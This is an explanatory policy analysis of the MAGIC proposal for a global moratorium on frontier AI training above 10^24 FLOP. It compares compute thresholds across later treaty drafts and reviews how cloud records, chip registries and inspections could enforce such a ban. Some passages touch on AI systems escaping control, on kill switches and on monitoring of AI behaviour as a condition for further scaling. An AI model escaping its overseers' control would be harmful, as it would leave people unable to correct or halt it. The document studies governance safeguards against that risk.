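# The MAGIC proposal's global moratorium on frontier AI: definition, enforcement and precedents

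## What the paper proposes, and why it joins a ban to one permitted laboratory

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a proposed international institution that would hold a worldwide monopoly on building the most advanced artificial intelligence. A moratorium would ban everyone else from using more than a set amount of computing power to train an AI model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the institution in a short paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though they concede that the term has no agreed definition.

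Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published the paper on 13 October 2023 and share equal credit for it. Hausenloy was then at UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore. Miotti, the corresponding author, worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Dennis was at Princeton University.

Less than three weeks later, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. By then the UN Secretary-General, the British prime minister and the head of OpenAI had all called for some kind of international body for AI, and the open question was how much power it should have. One approach on the summit's agenda, at the opposite end of the debate from MAGIC, was self-regulation through voluntary commitments, under which a company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and decides what to do about them. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a set of recommendations for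 the summit, called such commitments inappropriate and insufficient.

### Training, inference and compute

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of data through a program while a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training is done once and can take months. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody uses it. Both require compute, which means computing power and the specialised chips that supply it.

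The MAGIC proposal suggests, in a footnote, a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) per training run. FLOP is the usual measure of a training run and counts the total steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications, that it takes. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so ten thousand of them would reach the limit in about 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Real chips run well below their peak, so several days is more realistic.

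They count computation as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), explains that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that chips are physical objects that governments can find and count.

### What the ban covers, and what MAGIC may do

Countries that joined MAGIC would make it illegal to train a model above the limit anywhere else, and would order cloud-computing companies to block such runs on their territory. Somewhat smaller runs could go ahead under national oversight. The ban covers training, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose no matching limit on inference. They also speak of "nonproliferation" of AI models outside MAGIC, but don't say what that would mean for models already in use.

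The authors say most AI work would carry on as before, including narrow systems built for one field, such as medical imaging or fraud detection. The limit counts operations regardless of purpose, so a medical system is exempt only if it stays below the limit. For models below the limit, the authors rely on human oversight because, they say, these models take "supervised actions, not autonomous ones", but they offer no evidence for this.

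Besides holding a monopoly, MAGIC would aim to make AI as safe as possible by developing new designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would be among the most secure sites on Earth, cut off from the internet, with background checks, divided teams and the threat of prison for leaks. It would share the benefits of its work among all member states.

The paper gives two accounts of what MAGIC would build first. In one passage, MAGIC starts from the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and tries to produce equally capable models that are "provably safe". If it succeeds, it slowly moves on to more capable ones; if it cannot prove safety, it stops building and waits for new evidence. In a later passage, MAGIC begins with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,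 and turns to general-purpose AI only once its systems seem safe enough. MAGIC could pursue both at once, but the paper does not explain how they fit together, and the difference affects how much risk the laboratory would take on in its early years.

### The argument for a monopoly

Some proposals of the period relied on auditors who would examine a model after its developer had finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system may improve quickly during training and could become dangerous before any auditor had looked at it. They point out that governments do not wait for somebody to engineer a biological weapon before controlling the technology. They also argue that nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting its internals, since developers have found some abilities only after releasing a model to millions of users.

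If that is right, control has to come before and during development. Somebody must watch the training run and be able to abort it.

So far, though, this argument supports only supervision, which does not require a monopoly. Governments could place inspectors in every company that trains large models. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something close to that. Public AI safety institutes would evaluate each large model at intervals during development, and states would have to halt the work if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

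The rest of the argument depends on competition. Safer systems are less capable, a loss the authors call a "safety tax". A developer who connects a model to the internet and gives it more compute gets a more capable product that is easier to sell, so the less careful design tends to win in a market. In a footnote, the authors list a few safer designs, including Cognitive Emulation, a method of keeping a system predictable by having it imitate human-like reasoning, and concede that none can compete with ordinary opaque models that have more compute. On this view, a safe design has a future only if nobody is free to train unsafe models at a larger scale, so the proposal combines the permitted laboratory with a ban on everyone else.

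A ban with no laboratory would also end the competition, but the paper gives three reasons, in different places, for including one. First, research into safer designs has to happen somewhere, and some of it needs large models. Second, states with no chance of leading in AI would get a share of the results, which gives them a reason to sign. Third, the authors do not want a permanent prohibition, because they expect controllable general-purpose systems to be very valuable once somebody knows how to make them.

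Each of these has a drawback, which the paper mostly admits. It says that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise. Opening the research to every member would endanger secrecy, so it proposes that many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Many states would then be giving up the right to build advanced AI in return for benefits from a laboratory whose work they could not see. MAGIC might also withhold its safety findings from member states, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model would also make the largest models stronger. The most serious admission is that the paper lacks substantial empirical evidence for the safer designs and sees only a "theoretical possibility" of them. Any hope of the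 ban ending well depends on that possibility, though the ban itself does not.

### The route to a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the process starting with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development. Those moratoria would become the basis for an international treaty that creates MAGIC. Powerful states such as the US and China could champion it, with an early and credible promise that every other country may join.

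The authors say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what legislation would enforce it. They present MAGIC as "one possible scenario", not the only solution, and they think it could exist alongside other bodies, such as a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change. It is therefore fair to judge the paper on whether the arrangement would work if states agreed to it, as the authors claim, but not on its lack of a political strategy.

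Miotti's (2025) revised *Taking control* sets out a timetable in which one major country would cap AI training within its borders and draft a treaty, a second summit would consider the draft six months after the British summit, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. There was no such treaty when that year ended in November 2024.

### The objection to exempting MAGIC

Miotti also worked on a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). When it appeared online, a commenter approved of its omission of MAGIC and argued that exempting any laboratory from the limit would be a very bad idea. The reason for a limit is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that includes an international laboratory. A system that escaped MAGIC's control would be as dangerous as one that escaped the control of a company or an army.

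The commenter argued that if the limit is so low that crossing it is surely harmless, countries will want to cross it for important projects of their own, and if it is high enough that nobody can be sure, MAGIC cannot safely cross it either. The commenter added that people can accept a line that nobody may cross, but will not readily accept one that only a more responsible group may cross.

The paper's reply, in effect, is the rule that MAGIC starts at existing capability and stops if it cannot prove safety. This deals reasonably well with the early stage. A laboratory experimenting with models as capable as those already on the market adds little danger. Because it has a monopoly, it can also stop without losing to a rival, which no company in a race can do, and that is an advantage even if MAGIC knows no more than OpenAI.

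The rule helps much less at the next stage. In the paper's description, MAGIC proves that its current model is safe and then expands to a more capable one. But the paper opposes late auditing because abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and for the same reason a proof about one model gives limited assurance about its successor. The paper says overseers should be able to abort a run, which helps if the danger becomes apparent in time. It does not say what would count as proof or who would judge it.

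Miotti's revised text is stricter, allowing MAGIC to develop powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can do so safely. The draft treaty similarly bans systems above the limit without exception, then asks states to negotiate an agency that would study powerful AI and could lift the limit on compelling evidence of safety. Requiring evidence first is a better answer to the objection, but Miotti also acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Until they do, the rule would hold MAGIC at roughly existing capability if applied honestly, and the exemption would amount to a licence for safety research. The objection would still apply if the rule were interpreted loosely.

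A large part of the problem is therefore who applies it. *Taking control* would require companies working below the ban to convince an outside regulator that their systems are safe. But MAGIC would run the only laboratory above the ban, set the limit for everyone else and help decide when its own evidence was good enough. World leaders would share that last decision, but Miotti describes no independent body to check it.

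### What others have made of the idea

Miotti has stayed closest to the original proposal. *Taking control* makes MAGIC the first of its three recommendations and expands its duties. Besides doing research, the institution would enforce the limit on computation and maintain a "kill switch", a tested procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency.

Other proposals keep the laboratory but limit what it may do. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge that would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with the sole right to train models above one limit, and would set a higher limit that even the laboratory could not exceed. A framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would likewise bar everyone from work of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Such limits answer the objection more directly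 than the MAGIC paper does, because they do not depend on the laboratory's judgement of its own work.

Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international research institute. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would subject every developer above a compute threshold to the same audits. They also doubt part of the case for such an institute, because they find trade and benefit-sharing more promising than joint research as incentives for states to join an agreement. MAGIC included benefit-sharing from the start, but a treaty could offer it without building a laboratory.

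The proposal closest in structure to MAGIC is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note with a quite different aim. It also joins one international project to a ban on frontier training outside it, for the similar reason that a monopoly would leave room to slow down at dangerous moments. But this project would set out to build superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Two institutions with the same monopoly could therefore develop AI at very different speeds, depending on who governs them and what they are for. The note also lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising development, a danger that Hausenloy and colleagues hardly discuss.

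More recent proposals emphasise the ban rather than the laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. In late 2025, ControlAI, which Miotti lists as an affiliation in *Taking control*, joined a broad coalition demanding a ban on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the coalition wants work to stop until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

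## Defining frontier AI by computing power: the proposed limits and the measured record

A ban on frontier training needs a threshold that a government can apply to a particular training run. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two, both measured in the total FLOP a run uses. Any run that reached the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would face mandatory oversight in the country where it took place, with closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. States would by default prohibit any run that reached the higher one, the Horizon Threshold.

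The paper gives a figure for the Horizon Threshold but not for the Frontier Threshold. The figure is in a footnote to a sentence about runs that cloud companies must block, which identifies it as the Horizon Threshold. It is misprinted as "10²4" but is clearly meant to be 10^24, because Miotti and Wasil recommend that cap in *Taking control* and describe it as "around the size of ChatGPT".

### Why computation, and why 10^24

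Chips are easy to find and count, and Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud companies already track how much compute their customers use. A compute limit also applies regardless of how a model works, because every method needs computing power. One cap therefore covers language models, image generators and systems that learn by trial and reward, even if data and methods change. The forum post *Beyond the Threshold* adds that a FLOP limit is clear-cut because a run either used 10^26 operations or did not, while tests of ability rely on contested benchmarks.

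The authors concede that a limit based on compute works only while compute remains a good guide to a model's ability. If advanced models become smaller and cheaper to build, they write, such a limit "may become unviable".

They give little reason for choosing 10^24 in particular. The footnote only points to the compute that frontier models were using. *Taking control* gives more reasons, citing a 1998 forecast that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's high scores in law and college entrance exams, and predictions of AGI within a few years from the heads of AI companies. These are arguments for setting some limit soon, and they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. The report also warns that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is "too low", but it must mean too high.

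### What 10^24 operations can train

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs

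6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 chip might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a thousand of them would perform 10^24 operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of such limits, lists 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which also has 70 billion parameters. That figure is more than six times the limit and, by the same formula, implies about 15 trillion tokens.

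### The draft treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets the upper limit, which it calls the Moratorium Threshold, at 10^24 FLOP and the lower limit, the Danger Threshold, at 10^21 FLOP. The lower limit is low enough that a single H100 could reach it in 29 days. Anyone developing or using a system between the two limits would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

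The treaty also forbids more than the MAGIC paper does. States would ban civilians and armies from deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above the limit, as well as from developing them. A separate clause would ban human-level AI even below the compute limit, but the treaty's definition, human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", would be hard to apply in a dispute. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

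The draft treaty's definition of FLOP would need correcting before anyone signed, because it counts only 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, so a literal reading would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run.

### Where later proposals draw the line

The limits in later proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce such agreements, lists the limits in four proposals. The agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest ban, at the 2023 limit of 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would ban training above 10^25. The highest limit, 10^27, appears in both *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

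| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Oversight or licence from (FLOP) | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | 10^24 | no figure | none |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | none listed | none listed |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | monitoring from 16 H100s |
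| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^19 FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^20 FLOP per second |

Miotti's own limit thus rose a thousandfold in about two years. This is probably in part because *A Narrow Path* aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, which doesn't require banning models like those already on sale.

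The plan also relies less on a single number. If its speed limit applies to the cluster of chips doing the training, a cluster running at 10^19 operations a second would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. In 100 days it would reach about 9 × 10^25, so the speed limit would usually stop a developer well before the training limit did. The gap between the 2023 and 2025 texts is therefore smaller than it looks, though still large.

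*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has moved in the same direction. It would require a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, where the 2023 texts would have banned training outright. It would also prohibit certain abilities, such as improving other AI systems, at any level of compute.

### What a 10^24 ban would have stopped

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times the proposed limit, to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Inflection-2, from the same year, took 10^25 FLOP according to its developer, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives 3.9 × 10^24 for Anthropic's Claude 2. The limit would therefore have forced developers back from the level of autumn 2023 to training runs about a twentieth the size of GPT-4's. The MAGIC paper's ban on training would have left GPT-4 in use,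 but the treaty's ban on possession would have required its withdrawal.

Since then the number of models above the line has grown quickly. Scher and colleagues put it at 50 to 100 by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At about the same time, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might belong on the list. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from about 10 if investment stalled to about 80 if it boomed.

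Many of these figures are rough because companies rarely publish their training compute. Where Epoch AI infers it from a model's test scores, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty hardly matters for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the largest models are far above it. By mid-2026 the largest run with an Epoch AI estimate was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fivefold a year. A forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the leading models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27. If that is right, developers have already passed even the 10^27 limit in *A Narrow Path*, and a ban at 10^24 would now reduce the largest runs by a factor of more than a thousand.

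Governments have set higher computing thresholds for milder rules. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing possible "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same figure. None of these measures prohibits a training run for its size, whereas the MAGIC proposal would ban runs above a limit one-tenth of the EU's threshold.

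### How better methods erode the limit

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

At a threefold improvement a year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A result that took 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^22 in late 2026, and producing it in a month requires about 36 H100s instead of a thousand. The rate may well be higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that it was about fourfold a year, which would cut the number of chips to about 16. The fast end of the range in Ho and colleagues' study, a halving of the required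 compute every five months, would cut it to about seven.

If the efficiency gains hold at every scale, which is not certain, a legal training run of just under 10^24 FLOP today achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 used. A developer could therefore comply with an unrevised ban and still own the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

Compute has also become a poorer guide to which of the largest models is best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The shift may be temporary, as Epoch AI expected OpenAI's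 next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on each training run would not restrict those experiments, however many there were, if each stayed below it.

### Computation after training

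A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when answering a question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do this by producing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This computation does not count towards a training limit, and it makes the limit harder to check from outside. Epoch AI, for example, does not try to infer o1's training compute from its test scores, because the extra inference distorts them.

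Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. At the same speed, the thousand chips that trained it in a month could produce about seven trillion tokens in the next month. A company with more chips could run thousands of copies at once.

Developers can use some of that output to train another model, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't say whether the computation used to produce it would count toward the limit. They also don't say how to treat a run that starts from an existing model. If the count restarts at zero with each run, a developer could keep training the same model in steps of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the count includes the computation already used to train the existing model, even a small adjustment to a GPT-4-sized model would break the ban. Scher and colleagues partly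 address this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The speed limits in the two 10^27 proposals also affect inference, because a cap on operations per second restricts any use of the chips.

### Lowering the limit, and who pays

Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold over time to account for algorithmic progress. *Taking control* assigns the updates to MAGIC, while the draft treaty leaves them to the yearly conferences until an agency takes over. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains Scher and colleagues' choices, also allows for progress in methods before an agreement takes effect.

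If efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP today and 1.4 × 10^21 by late 2029 to hold ability at the level that 10^24 FLOP produced in late 2023. One or two H100s could perform the 2029 amount in a month. Each cut weakens the MAGIC proposal's assurance that most AI work could carry on as before. Google's Gemma 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance*. That is well within the original limit but nearly seven times today's adjusted one. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, all of which would exceed the adjusted limit, as would some smaller models.

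*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original limit of 10^24 as the most cautious option but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily, and recommends using compute mainly as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Epoch AI points out that a fixed limit catches more models every year, so regulators would have to handle the growing number or raise the limit. A regulator with limited staff therefore has reason to raise it, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Raising the limit may be acceptable if it serves only as a filter, but a ban meant to keep a certain level of ability out of reach has to lower it, even if that burdens ordinary developers, and the lower the limit, the harder it is to police.

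### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting what training produces instead of the compute it uses. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

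Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour has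 reached a concrete milestone.

Such a limit would solve much of the problem that algorithmic progress creates for a FLOP limit. A developer with a better method would reach the prohibited score with less compute and have to stop sooner, without a conference having to revise the limit. Developers can also measure the loss during a run, which fits the MAGIC paper's requirement that someone be able to abort the run.

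Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity describes a model only as it was before post-training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". A FLOP limit that counted every stage of training would cover reinforcement learning but not inference.

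Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game and that companies cannot compare their scores, because each one tests on its own private code. A common test would make the scores comparable but easier to game, since a developer could train on the test material. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies, who would need access to the model and a test text that its developer had never seen. By contrast, an inspector can estimate the most compute a site could have used from the number of chips and how long they ran.

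## Monitoring and enforcing the ban: what technical studies show

Inspectors can make such an estimate only at sites they know about and may enter. The MAGIC paper relies first on cloud providers to block forbidden runs, while member states verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, members would also record AI chips in a directory and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement.

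### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments would need no new domestic monitoring, since almost all AI companies work with a cloud provider that already tracks their use.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers can see of their customers' activity. Providers hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these they could probably work out whether a job is a large training run and how much compute it has used, but they would still have to develop the techniques. Without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot tell what a model was trained on or which safety tests it went through.

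Billing records are a good start for monitoring a limit measured in FLOP, because providers already charge by the chip-hour. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by readiness and classes these records as usable now. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though only with cooperative customers.

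However, the records have gaps. Each provider sees only its own machines, and nobody combines the records of different companies. Some AI developers, including Meta, also run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing. A law could do this, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast networking. Such a cluster could reach the MAGIC limit in under three hours at peak speed, so the rule did not cover most of the clusters that could be used to break the proposed ban. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the US all rely on the compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Governments would therefore have to build much of the domestic monitoring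 that the MAGIC paper treats as unnecessary.

### How many actors could break the ban

The paper also cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, lead author of the cloud study, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. This estimate may still be roughly right for the largest models. Completing a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost about $4.5 billion.

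But the ban would begin far below the state of the art. At the same price, a thousand H100s, which can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, cost about $31 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that, and renting the chips for a month would cost much less. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That is enough for more than 3,000 clusters of a thousand chips. These figures don't show how many owners have such a cluster, but 30 is almost certainly far too low for a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

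### The chip directory and export controls

Hausenloy and colleagues take the idea of a chip directory from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. The directory would account for every specialised AI chip, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

New AI chips are much easier to track than those already sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. In 2023, Shavit already counted hundreds of thousands of chips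 in circulation, many without the necessary security features, and warned that governments might be unable to find them all.

MAGIC's members would also withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The United States already has similar controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Shavit notes that the official reasons included concern that the chips might help develop weapons against the United States or commit human rights abuses.

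The current US controls on chip exports serve American interests against China. They leave American companies free to train models of any size, and China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to limit its own training. Under the MAGIC proposal, a country could get access to chips by joining and complying, and the exporting countries would be under the same ban. Shavit suggests that verification could bring the current controls closer to this arrangement, because the two governments might be able to reverse some restrictions if they agreed on permitted uses and could check them.

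Customs rules and licences already exist, but there is no means of checking how chips are used after they are sold. Ansari notes that export controls alone cannot establish who uses a chip after its sale, or for what. They also work only while a few suppliers dominate. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own chip supply chain, and the further it develops, the less China would lose by staying outside an agreement.

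### What would follow a violation

The MAGIC paper does not say who would inspect, what would count as proof of compliance, or what would happen to a violator besides losing access to chips. A footnote likens mutual verification to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspections of hardware or tests of finished models. But the paper elsewhere dismisses tests of finished models as too late.

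In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil add sanctions to persuade states to join, and "typical diplomatic measures" to stop non-members from building AI smarter than humans. They don't say what should happen to a member that cheats.

The plan for an emergency shutdown is more specific. A government would keep a register of all AI development above a compute threshold, maintain a direct line to the developers, and have a small team watch for danger. If the team judged the risk too high, the government would tell the company or its cloud provider to stop the training run or withdraw the model. Every few months the government would hold a drill, for instance by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

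The drills are a good idea because they would show in advance how long a shutdown takes. But the system works only if the company cooperates. It could not stop a training run that the government had not found, or recall a model that people had already downloaded.

### Checking a training run

Shavit's three-part scheme addresses the question of proof. It assumes that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply.

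1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, meaning the internal numbers of the model in training.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that inspectors know how many there should be.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot of model weights they find, the developer must produce the transcript of the training run it came from, and the two sides check together that retraining from the transcript would have produced those weights. A snapshot with no valid transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. Inspectors can also use the transcript to compare the run's compute with the limit. Cryptographic fingerprints stand in for the weights and data, so the developer can keep them secret.

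Sampling makes chip inspections manageable. If one chip in a hundred took part in an illegal run, a random sample of 300 would have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of including at least one of them. Smaller violations would require larger samples for the same confidence, about 3,000 chips if only one in a thousand took part.

Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems, some of which may prove unsolvable. The scheme also covers only training. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues adopted the scheme's directory but not its method of checking training runs.

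Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a broader system with two checks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI chips were as described and within the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit the weaker check, so a strong system for declared runs is of little use if nobody looks for hidden sites.

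The study, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which record what each chip does;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

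Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so verification could continue if one failed. The last three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could still get around them until research advances substantially. Ansari similarly concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed, and cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

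The system that Baker and colleagues describe, which was among the more ambitious available in 2025, could also miss a run just above the MAGIC limit. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Even two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit.

### The MIRI agreement

In a draft agreement, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answer most of the questions the MAGIC paper leaves open. The United States and China would form the agreement's first Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Both countries would also verify compliance independently through their intelligence services.

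Within 120 days, every member would have to place all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s in declared sites. Even at a favourable speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Members would update a register of their chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, supported by cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

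The agreement would also ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that makes the agreement harder to verify. The MAGIC proposal does not restrict work on more efficient methods outside its laboratory. Scher and colleagues regard the research restrictions as regrettable but necessary, since better methods would otherwise undo the limit on compute. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Even so, a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on compute, and they acknowledge that a small secret group might escape notice.

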